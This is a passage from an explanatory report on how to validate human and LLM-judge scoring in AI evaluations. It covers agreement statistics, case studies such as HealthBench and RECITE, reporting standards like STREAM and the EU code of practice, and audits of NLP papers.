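F1 combines precision and recall, as it does for word overlap. The researchers calculated it for each label and averaged the results, giving common labels more weight. They set a pass mark of 0.70, which can be too easy to reach when one label dominates. If 10% of outlets were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged any would have a weighted F1 of 0.85. Its *macro F1*, the unweighted average, would be only 0.47. The actual judge had a macro F1 of 0.95 for state control, so it was clearly detecting state-controlled outlets. Its macro F1 for type of source was 0.75, which suggests it did worse on some of the rarer types.

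Political lean failed the first test, at 0.65, but the researchers tested the judge on it anyway. The F1 of 0.79 shows that the judge can often reproduce the settled labels, but another pair of experts might have produced different ones. The paper also reports alpha for the experts but F1 for the judge on the test set, so readers can't tell whether the judge agreed with an expert as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

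The researchers then asked two AI coding agents to build their own judges of source quality without the experts' standards or labels. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. Some of this gap was inevitable because the agents had never seen the experts' definition of a bad source. Even the expert-guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts on a response's overall sourcing quality, so a judge can label individual citations well and still give an unreliable overall score.

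### Why human agreement is a yardstick but not a ceiling

Evaluators usually compare a model judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other, rather than to 100%, because agreement between humans shows how hard the task is. If two physicians agree on 75% of verdicts, it would be unreasonable to reject a judge for agreeing with each of them on only 75%. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, measures agreement between two physicians before measuring its judge's agreement with them.

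A model judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with one another. Suppose each rater's score is the answer's true score plus independent random error, and the reliability of one rater is 0.49. Two raters' scores would then have a correlation of 0.49, because both contain errors. A judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.70 with either rater, because only the rater's score contains errors, and 0.86 with the average of three raters.

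In HealthBench, for example, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met 34 shared criteria and compared them with verdicts from its judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, and its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another.

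Macro F1 suits these data because the physicians marked 77% of verdicts as "met", and a judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

*MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same cases. The judge reached a macro F1 of 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705), while physicians reached 0.672 when each was compared with the others on the same case. So the judge agreed with a typical physician slightly more than another physician did. A judge could also score high by reproducing a mistake that most physicians share, so this result doesn't show that it is a better doctor.

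Some disagreement among human raters may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Supplying the missing context might therefore raise agreement among physicians and give the model judge a clearer target, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

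*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a rule for accepting a model judge by comparing it with physicians. Three senior physicians separately assessed answers to 159 questions, and their majority vote supplied the reference labels. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. The second condition is flawed because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier for a weak judge to pass.

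### RECITE: good scores, doubtful verdicts

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested whether language models could revise the eligibility rules for clinical trials. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each revision with the one the trial's organisers had made and scored the match from 0 to 4. It also separately labelled each revision acceptable or not.

Ten experts rated 160 held-out revisions, which produced 200 pairs of human and model ratings. On the 0-to-4 scale, quadratic-weighted kappa between the judge and humans was 0.694. Between humans it ranged from 0.531 to 0.823, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as a typical expert did. On the yes-or-no question, kappa between the judge and humans was only 0.292, with a standard deviation of 0.286. Ro and Abbasi-Asl therefore used the 0-to-4 score as their main measure, and argue that a yes-or-no verdict discards information about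 partial agreement.

Quadratic weights also help to explain the gap, because they barely penalise the one-point differences that can separate an acceptable revision from an unacceptable one. The judge scored 66.5% of GPT-4.1's revisions at least 3 out of 4, meaning "largely equivalent" to the real one, but rated only 4% acceptable. Which model ranked first also depended on the measure. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share of acceptable revisions, at 38%, but several models had higher average scores.

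The 0.694 is reasonable support for using the judge to compare models by their average scores. The evidence is weak for relying on its yes-or-no verdict about whether a particular revision is fit to use. The paper gives no human range for that verdict, so the experts may have struggled with it too.

### DramaChain Bench: what people can't agree on

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test. Three annotators scored each of 5,569 items, such as storyboards, images and video clips, on the dimensions that applied to it. For each of the 63 dimensions, the researchers correlated the judge's scores with the annotators' average. As a human baseline, they also calculated how well each annotator's scores matched the average of the others.

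Across the 63 dimensions, the two figures had a correlation of 0.418, so the judge tended to do better where the annotators agreed more, which supports testing the experts first. But 0.418² is only 0.17, so human agreement accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the judge's performance between dimensions, and there are large exceptions:

| Dimension | Annotators with one another | Judge with annotators |
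|---|---|---|
| Storyboard keeps the script's dialogue | 0.442 | 0.728 |
| Storyboard handles audiovisual style well | 0.041 | 0.265 |
| Storyboard adds little that is not in the script | −0.023 | 0.110 |
| Sound matches the picture in a clip | 0.448 | 0.075 |

The judge did well on dialogue because it could compare the storyboard with the script line by line. People judged the match between sound and picture fairly consistently, but the judge did badly on it, probably because it could not perceive the timing well enough. On audiovisual style, the judge's figure is more than six times the human baseline, but the annotators barely agreed with each other. Shi and colleagues warn that beating such a low baseline does not show the judge's scores are valid.

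The judge was much better at ranking the models that made the dramas than at scoring individual items. Its correlation with human scores averaged 0.918 for whole models and 0.379 for single items. Errors on single items partly cancel out over hundreds of items, as they do with human raters. Each ranking covered only six to nine models, though, so 0.918 is less precise than it looks.

A judge that ranks models well can also misjudge whether their work is usable. The benchmark treats 3.0 out of 5 as the line between usable work and work that needs redoing. The judge ranked the image models almost exactly as people did, but for sets of images covering a whole episode, its average score was 3.30, while the annotators' was 2.74.

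### What did the Personal Health Agent rubric lose?

The model judge in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* seems to agree with human experts about as often as they agree with one another. Ten data scientists used a rubric to rate 141 plans for analysing health data. On the test set, they agreed with one another on 82.2% of rubric items, and the judge agreed with them on 82.4%. Total scores calculated from the judge's answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.838 with those calculated from the experts' answers.

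These figures cover the 26 items left after the researchers removed 7 of the original 33, which they said were subjective or rarely mattered to the final score. Removing them raised agreement between the experts on the full dataset only from 78.4% to 80.2%.

Low agreement doesn't fully explain which items the researchers removed. They removed an item on whether the summary statistics used hard-coded values, although experts had agreed on it 86.7% of the time, and another on whether the plan considered how the data were distributed, which had 82.4% agreement. They kept an item on whether a plan needed a statistical test, although experts agreed on it only 56.5% of the time.

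The shorter rubric leaves a gap in what the judge checks. The original rubric asked whether the plan should consider the distribution when it summarised the data. Experts agreed on the answer only 44.2% of the time, which is a good reason to distrust the item, but plans can still make the mistake it was meant to catch. Suppose someone walks 3,000 steps on most days but 40,000 on two hiking days. A plan that reports only the average would make that person look more active than they usually are. The shorter rubric asks about distributions only when a plan uses a statistical test. An evaluator who relies on this judge should have a person check the summary statistics, or rewrite the dropped items with examples and test them again.

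### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report their judge's repeatability separately from its agreement with experts. Two runs of the judge agreed 88.3% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731. In a separate review, the judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Running the judge ten more times would give a more precise estimate of its repeatability but no more information about its agreement with experts.

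In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them. It gave 59 of the 60 interpretations in the human-rated sample the top score for coherence. A judge like that will look almost perfectly repeatable, but its scores don't distinguish better interpretations from worse ones.

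On another metric, faithfulness, the judge varied its scores but applied a different standard from the human raters. When one speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," a model interpreted this as astonishment. Human raters gave the interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 because the speaker had not explicitly said they were astonished. Repeating the prompt would probably produce the same literal reading.

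Evaluators also check for three common biases, each of which can survive repeated runs.

In pairwise comparisons, a judge may show *position bias* by favouring whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last. Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found this sensitivity to order in judges of computer code. The evaluator can show the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge picks the answer in the same position both times, it has not consistently preferred either answer, and the evaluator can record a tie.

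*Length bias* is a tendency to reward longer answers whatever their quality. Evaluators can test for it by adding harmless repetition to some answers and checking whether their scores rise. Comparing the judge with human raters may not reveal this bias, since people can share it.

*Own-family bias* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or developer. Ro and Abbasi-Asl used GPT-4o both as the judge and as a model under test, and did not report whether its agreement with experts differed for its own revisions. For storyboards, Shi and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to depend less on a single family. Averaging halves a preference that only one judge has, but doesn't remove it. Both judges also wrote storyboards, coming second and fourth out of 20 models. They may deserve those places, but no human rated their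 storyboards.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests how much results depend on the judge by having three models from different families grade the same HealthBench answers, with everything else held constant. If the results differ, at least one judge is unreliable. Agreement between the judges can't replace expert labels, though, because they may all make the same mistakes.

### When to check a judge again

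A validation result applies to one judge, with one prompt and rubric, on the kinds of answers the experts labelled. Changing any of these can make the result out of date.

Replacing or upgrading a judge can change scores even if the system under test stays the same and the new judge passes the same check against physicians' verdicts. *MeditronFO* compared the scores that Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 gave the same model on HealthBench. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations, and the difference varied by type of criterion, so subtracting a constant could not correct it. The two judges' macro F1 scores against physicians were still close (0.698 and 0.709), because the physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 criteria shared across conversations.

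A model judge that can stand in for human raters on one type of task may not be able to on another. Shi and colleagues measured cinematic expressiveness in both storyboards and video. The judge's correlation with annotators was above the human baseline on all four expressiveness dimensions for storyboards, but below it on all eleven for video.

Using a rubric in a new country can have a similar effect, even when the judge applies it correctly. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of HealthBench's criteria into Japanese with a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicines and health services. Among criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of the judge's verdicts differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing again. The models' rankings stayed similar, so someone who looked only at the leaderboard could have missed the problem.

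A judge that can reject bad answers may not be able to tell good ones apart, because errors become harder to spot as answers improve. In Han and colleagues' study, the judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom but ordered the top three differently. GDPval's automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The three physicians in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* labelled answers from only one system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their labels are weaker evidence of how the judge would handle answers from a better system.

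The health service can keep a fixed set of expert-labelled answers and run every new version of the judge on it to check whether the judge has changed. It also needs fresh expert labels whenever the chatbot changes, because the old answers don't contain the new chatbot's mistakes. If the judge and the clinicians agree about 85% of the time, roughly 200 freshly labelled answers are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points.

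Unsafe answers matter most, but a random sample of 200 answers may contain too few of them to show whether the judge can catch them. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, the sample will contain only about four. The service should therefore add answers it already suspects are unsafe and some with planted errors, and report separately how many of these the judge catches.

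## Which classes of score need inter-rater reliability evidence?

The health service can't pay two people to score everything its chatbot writes, so it has to decide which scores need evidence of inter-rater reliability. As a working principle for most cases, a score needs this evidence if another qualified rater following the same protocol could have given a different score.

The rater has to be qualified because a layperson's disagreement with a pharmacist about a drug interaction is little evidence about the pharmacist's reliability. Qualified raters can also disagree without being careless. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe "rating indeterminacy", in which the criteria for an item allow more than one valid interpretation, so several ratings may be reasonable. An evaluator who collects only one rating per item can't see when this happens.

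### Applying the principle

An automated metric has no raters, so an agreement coefficient for its scoring would be meaningless. However, the human judgement behind the metric can still need reliability evidence. If a second microbiologist could have chosen a different correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the evaluator needs evidence that experts agree on the answer key.

Structured human review always needs inter-rater reliability evidence. A rubric is supposed to make the score depend on the answer and not on who reads it, and agreement between raters is the most direct test of whether it does. Expert judgement needs this evidence even more, because the protocol may do little to make experts apply the same standard. Scores from a model judge need two comparisons, one between the human raters and one between those raters and the judge.

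For the medical chatbot, a program checks format compliance, so that score needs no inter-rater agreement figure. The health service should still check the program by hand on a few dozen answers, since a program that looks for sources at the very end might fail an answer that adds "Get well soon" after them. For citation correctness, checking whether a link opens needs no agreement figure, but judging whether the page supports the claim does, because two trained raters could disagree.

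Clarity scores need agreement figures from trained raters, and clinical safety scores need them from clinicians. Unsafe answers are rare, so the service should report agreement on the "unsafe" label separately.

The evidence a tone score needs depends on what the service wants to know. If trained raters score tone against anchors, the score needs the same evidence as a clarity score. If the service asks patients whether they found an answer friendly, their scores could easily differ without any of them being wrong about their own reaction. The service then needs enough patients of the right kinds, and should report the spread of their ratings.

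Two raters can estimate how reliable their scoring is by independently scoring the same random sample of answers and dividing the rest, provided they don't know which answers are in the sample and so take no extra care over them. The sample won't reveal a mistaken verdict on an answer that only one person read, so a clinic that releases answers one at a time may want two clinicians to review each.

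### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, applies much the same principle. It exempts multiple-choice tests from its criteria on graders, although developers still have to explain where the answer key came from. For other tests, it has three criteria for human graders and three for model graders. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and one point for meeting it in full.

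| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| Human grading process | What the instructions said and whether grading was blind | Graders per item and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa |
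| Model judge | The base model | Any modifications, such as extra training |
| Model grading process | The rubric or instructions and how the judge assessed answers | An example prompt, and whether the developer combined several scores per answer |
| Validation of the model judge | Whether the developer compared it with human experts, another model judge or nothing | An agreement statistic and whether the comparison covered the whole test, or a reason for not validating |

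The minimum standard for reporting agreement between human graders is weak, since a developer can earn half a point by writing that "agreement was high" without giving a number. Full credit requires a statistic. If none is suitable, for instance because the test has too few questions, the developer must say so and briefly describe the graders' disagreements. Whatever the statistic, developers should also flag any disagreement that has important implications for what the model can do.

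STREAM accepts Spearman correlation as a suitable statistic, although this compares only the order of two graders' scores, so it doesn't detect when one grader is harsher than the other. That matters if the developer treats a model as dangerous above a certain score, because the choice of grader could then determine whether the model exceeds that score.

The criteria for model judges have two larger gaps. A developer who never validated the judge can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. STREAM also has no criterion for agreement among the human experts used for validation. In its example of good reporting, three microbiologists grade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have an average correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. Without a figure for agreement among the three microbiologists, a reader can't tell whether 0.8 is close to what another expert would achieve.

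STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so it sets no pass mark for agreement. A developer that reports an alpha of 0.1 and describes its graders properly gets full credit, and readers must decide for themselves to distrust the result. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a report gets no credit for an agreement figure given only in the benchmark's original paper. This is sensible where the developer used new graders, because the original figure doesn't measure their agreement. Developers may keep hazardous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

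STREAM is a voluntary proposal whose first version dates from August 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a follow-up from October, treats that version as current and expects updates.

### Official guidance and legal duties

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter than STREAM about validation. It advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, whether the scores come from fixed programs or model judges, and calls this check "one of the most important procedural differences" from human grading.

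The network puts its other suggestions more softly. Evaluators "may also consider" using several judges or rubrics, computing inter-rater agreement and applying *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a human-scored sample to correct the average of a larger set of automated scores:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose a model judge passes 92% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the judge passes 93% and a clinician passes 86%. The corrected pass rate is 92% + (86% − 93%) = 85%.

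The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with the clinician. Suppose that in 9% of the sample the judge gives a pass and the clinician a fail, and in 2% the reverse happens. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the clinician's 200 verdicts alone, so the judge's 10,000 scores add very little precision. The correction also moves the result towards the standard of whoever scored the sample. If that was one unusually strict clinician, the corrected rate will be too low, and the error can only be detected by having a second clinician rate the sample.

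Canada's AI safety institute gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government's innovation department, ISED. The institute asks evaluators to disclose the rubric they gave to human raters, the prompt and version of any model judge, and how far people audited automated scores. It doesn't specifically ask how well the human raters agreed.

The US draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is also voluntary. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers only automated benchmarks, so it is not intended as a standard for human grading.

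The EU AI Act imposes legal duties concerning model evaluations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these companies, including through fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, and the European Commission says signatories gain more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's section on the most advanced models, commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but exempts lighter checks during development.

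Agreement between raters appears only in the chapter's glossary. The entry on internal validity lists eleven ways in which a company may show that its results are accurate. One is to avoid bias in labelling, for example "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". A signatory that blinds its raters could therefore follow the code without reporting an agreement coefficient.

Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they scored their evaluations and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to measure agreement between graders, but the office can ask for more and could have its own experts grade them. The law requires these companies to evaluate their models, and the code commits its signatories to doing so rigorously. Reporting agreement is one suggested way to show that rigour.

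### Does an expert's authority replace agreement?

A hospital might argue that its senior doctors don't need an inter-rater reliability check because they have years of training, are accountable for their decisions, and already give advice that people follow without asking for a kappa.

This argument works when the expert's decision is the outcome the evaluator wants to measure. If a benchmark asks whether a project would accept a piece of code, and one maintainer makes that decision, the maintainer's verdict determines the answer even if a second programmer disagrees. The evaluator might still want to know whether the maintainer would decide the same way next week.

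Clinical safety is different because a doctor's approval doesn't make an answer safe. Two equally senior doctors can also reach opposite verdicts, and then seniority is no reason to prefer either one. If Jafari and colleagues had hired only one of their three equally qualified psychiatrists, the choice could have changed the chatbots' scores for boundaries a great deal.

The published standards treat graders' credentials and agreement between graders as separate matters. McCaslin and colleagues ask for both when experts grade a test. The EU code requires rigorous evaluations and, separately, qualified evaluation teams. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field.

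Expertise is a good reason to consider a pharmacist's judgement about a drug interaction more valid than a lay rater's, but the evaluator still doesn't know how often a second pharmacist would have caught the same interaction. The scarcity of experts justifies having them double-rate a smaller sample.

### When double rating is difficult

**Only one expert is available.** McCaslin and colleagues cite research by Shoufan and Damiani, which found that security assessments were especially unreliable when there were few experts. The best remedy is to bring in a second expert for a day to rate a random sample.

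If that is impossible, the same expert can rate some answers again a few weeks later. This shows whether the expert is consistent, but usually overstates how well two experts would agree, because lasting personal preferences count as consistency. Suppose the variance in one expert's scores is 0.8, of which 0.4 comes from differences in quality that any expert would recognise, 0.3 from this expert's lasting preferences for particular kinds of answer, and 0.1 from random error. The two reliabilities, assuming a second expert has equally strong but unrelated preferences, are:

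- Same expert twice: (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.88
- Two different experts: 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50

Low agreement between one expert's repeated scores is a clear warning that the scores are unreliable, but even high agreement is little evidence of whether other experts would agree. The evaluator should therefore present the score as one expert's opinion.

**The raters agree on scores by discussion.** The evaluator can still calculate agreement from the scores the raters recorded before the discussion. In another of STREAM's examples, three graders score each question independently and differ on 23% of questions. They discuss each of these for 15 minutes and exclude the 7% of responses on which they can't reach consensus.

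The initial ratings can't show whether another panel would reach the same final scores. To find out, the evaluator could divide six experts into two panels and have each panel separately discuss the same 30 answers.

Exclusions also need reporting because they can change the result. If 7% of responses are excluded and 80% of the remaining 93% pass, the pass rate on the full set could be anywhere from 74% (if all the excluded responses would have failed) to 81% (if they would all have passed).

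An agreement coefficient is not useful when it is based on too few items. Suppose two experts grade 12 long answers as pass or fail. They agree on five passes and five fails, and each passes one answer that the other fails. Percent agreement is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 95%. Kappa is 0.67, but changing one verdict could raise it to 0.83 or lower it to 0.50.

The evaluator can instead publish all 24 verdicts and explain the two disagreements. This takes up very little space and gives more detail than the brief description STREAM asks for as a fallback.

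Grading smaller units can also help by providing more judgements to compare. A test of 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps each has about 288 steps to grade. Steps from the same question are not independent, so the confidence interval has to account for the grouping. Graders who agree on single steps may still disagree about whether the whole procedure would work.

An evaluator with no second rater can use known-good items, such as the previously accepted code that METR gave to maintainers, to measure how often raters reject good work. The evaluator also needs known-bad items to measure how often raters accept bad work.

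Let *a* be the share of known-safe answers that a doctor passes, *b* the share of answers with planted errors that the doctor passes, and *s* the unknown share of the chatbot's answers that are really safe. The doctor's overall pass rate *p* combines correct passes and mistaken ones:

*p* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Rearranging gives

*s* = (*p* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If the doctor passes 90% of the known-safe answers, 20% of the answers with planted errors and 76% of the chatbot's answers, the estimate is (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. An evaluator with only the known-safe answers would have to assume that *b* is zero and would get 0.76 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 84%.

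Testing a doctor on answers with planted errors can be better than double rating for estimating an average, because a second doctor may make the same mistakes as the first. The test assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the chatbot's real ones, and it can't show which individual verdicts another doctor would have changed. It is rarely possible for tone or clarity, because there may be no answers whose correct score everyone accepts.

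### Requirements by class

The substitutes in this table are weaker than the evidence they replace unless otherwise noted. An evaluator who uses one should explain why.

| Class of score | Evidence needed | Acceptable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metric | A hand check of the program's verdicts on a representative sample; no agreement coefficient for the scoring itself | For a simple rule such as a word limit, tests on examples with known results |
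| Answer key behind an automated metric | Agreement between qualified people who answer or check the items independently | A reliable reference that settles the answer, which is at least as good |
| Structured human review | An agreement coefficient from independent ratings of a random sample | With too few items, every rating and an explanation of each disagreement |
| Expert judgement by individuals | The same coefficient, with the experts' qualifications | Known-good and known-bad items; failing that, repeat ratings by one expert, with the score presented as that expert's opinion |
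| Expert judgement by discussion | Agreement before discussion, and the number of items excluded | If nobody recorded the first ratings, a second panel's scores for a sample, which are better evidence about the final scores |
| Model judge | Agreement between human raters, then between the judge and those raters, on a representative sample | Items whose correct scores are already known; agreement with another model judge is not enough |
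| Users' own opinions | The number and kinds of users, and the spread of their ratings | None needed, since users do not have to agree |

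## How is inter-rater reliability reported in practice?

Published research often omits the evidence needed to show that its scores are reliable. Two 2026 audits measured how often this happens in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces chatbots and translation systems. Both examined papers from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body.

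### A hand-coded audit of 284 papers

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) audited papers on long-form generation, in which a model writes free-form text such as summaries, stories or dialogue. They filtered 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 using keywords and a majority vote of three language models, and found 1,891 that seemed to combine long-form generation with human evaluation. They sampled 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, to code by hand. After reading them, they rejected 72 as false positives, leaving 284.

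The coders answered 37 questions about each paper, 20 of which covered core criteria for reproducing a human evaluation. They gave credit for even minimal information on a criterion. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20, since some criteria don't apply to every design. The most common total was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
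|---|---|
| Dimensions rated | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Number of items used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| A statistical calculation of how many items to rate | 0% |

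Among papers that gave the number of raters, three was the most common (32%), followed by two (20%). Only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement. In some of the others, the raters may have settled their scores by discussion. Mei and colleagues accept that an agreement figure may be unnecessary in that case, although researchers could still calculate one from the ratings given before the discussion.

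Many of the agreement figures are hard to interpret because few papers gave the number of items behind them.

These omissions matter more when researchers use human ratings to validate a model judge, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in such studies.

The audit's appendix understates the uncertainty in its percentages. It gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for the share of papers that reported agreement (46%), but the usual formula gives √(0.46 × 0.54/284), or about 3 points. The researchers resampled the papers 500 times, and dividing 3 points by √500 gives 0.13. The appendix therefore seems to report the precision of the simulation, not how much the result might change with a different sample of papers. A 95% confidence interval for the share is about 40% to 52%.

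The coders also looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper. A missing detail does not prove bad practice, since researchers may train their raters without mentioning it.

### Why the audit's own agreement figures conflict

In Mei and colleagues' study, three of the five coders trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers, discussed their answers with the two lead authors, and then coded five more. Mei and colleagues compared the answers on those five papers with the lead authors' consensus. They report one set of results in their methods section and a different set in a sample paragraph that they recommend as a minimum template for other researchers, although that paragraph also describes five papers and 155 questions per coder.

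| Type of question | Methods section | Sample paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81%, kappa 0.51 | 73%, kappa 0.54 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 69%, kappa 0.52 | Kappa 0.25–0.3 for all multiple choice |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 53%, kappa 0.46 | |

The paper does not explain the difference. The 73% probably covers every type of question, because the methods section gives the same figure for the coders' overall agreement after training. If so, the sample paragraph applies it to the yes-or-no questions by mistake.

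The kappa of 0.54 also suggests that both it and the 73% agreement rate cover all the questions, not just the yes-or-no ones. When two raters agree on 73% of yes-or-no questions, their kappa can't be higher than about 0.50. An average over three coders could reach 0.54, but only if some agreed with the lead authors much more than others did. Questions with more possible answers have lower chance agreement, so the same 73% would give a higher kappa.

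This can't be the whole explanation. Weighting the methods section's percentages by the number of questions of each type (115, 30 and 10) gives an overall agreement of 77%, not 73%. The multiple-choice kappas are also much lower in the sample paragraph than in the methods section, so the sample paragraph may contain results from an earlier draft or round of coding. Both passages also reverse the usual Landis and Koch labels, with the methods section calling kappas of 0.52 and 0.46 "fair" and the sample paragraph calling 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate".

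Both sets of figures come from only five papers. In the main audit, the coders worked on separate batches, and a lead author spot-checked 105 of the papers that others had coded. Most of the coding behind the audit's results therefore has no agreement coefficient.

### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers by using a language model to code them. The researchers searched titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then extracted details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. In these tasks, people label, rate or write text. Coding each task separately matters because a paper may use doctors for one task and crowd workers for another.

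To test the model, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 papers. At least two worked independently on each paper before the group settled their disagreements. Their original answers matched 79.2% of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585, but some questions were much harder than others:

| Question about the task | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| What was the value of the agreement coefficient? | 93.0% | 0.90 |
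| Did the raters receive training? | 83.1% | 0.63 |
| How many items did people annotate? | 49.3% | 0.45 |
| How expert were the raters? | 52.1% | 0.35 |
| Could a reader get the full guidelines? | 66.2% | 0.33 |
| Did the researchers filter out bad annotations? | 66.2% | 0.19 |

When two researchers read the same paper, they agreed on the number of annotated items only about half the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues take the moderate agreement partly as evidence that papers describe their procedures unclearly.

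The average alpha is slightly too high. None of the 72 tasks came with information on raters' political orientation, so alpha for that question is undefined, but the average includes it as a perfect 1. Leaving it out lowers the average to 0.57.

Gemini's answers matched the settled ones 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.606, which the researchers describe as comparable to human agreement. But settled answers should contain fewer errors than one person's, which makes them easier to match. When the researchers compared Gemini with individual coders' original answers, percent agreement fell to 74.8%, below the 79.2% agreement between people, although alpha barely changed at 0.602.

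Papers reported where the raters came from for 90.4% of tasks in the full set, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and gave access to usable guidelines for 34.1%. The recruitment figure depends on a loose definition that accepts "students" or "the authors" as an answer. Mei and colleagues looked for the recruitment platform and found it in only 35% of papers.

The figure for raters' expertise, 86.5%, is similarly generous because it includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini classed as needing no specialist knowledge. Only 47% of tasks came with a description of how much relevant expertise the raters had.

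According to the appendix, 42% of tasks from 2022 to 2025 had a named agreement measure, up from 34% in the previous four years. Some of the remaining tasks had only one rater, so they had no agreement to report. The appendix also lists agreement values as reported for over 99% of tasks, which must be an error, since most tasks have no named measure.

Researchers documented annotation less fully when evaluating a model than when building a dataset, and this gap lasted throughout the period. Evaluation papers more often failed to report recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that some authors may rate their own systems' output without saying so, which would be a serious omission because those authors have a stake in the result.

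The keyword search favours papers that feature annotation prominently, so the audit may overstate how well the field reports it. A comparison with a random sample found differences in both directions. The statistically significant ones averaged 5.2 percentage points, and the largest was 18.

### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022, ACL conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, in which authors answer questions about their data, annotation and ethics. The checklist looks effective in a before-and-after comparison. The share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025, and the share with rater training rose from 13% to 21%.

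But reporting was already improving before 2022. To allow for this, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

reporting score = applicable details reported ÷ all applicable details

For example, a task with 12 applicable details scores 0.5 if 6 of them are reported. Agreement is not applicable when there is only one rater, so a single-rater study can score higher than a three-rater study that omits agreement. The score therefore measures how completely the evaluation was described rather than its quality.

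They then fitted an *interrupted time series*, which compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

score = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × (year × after)

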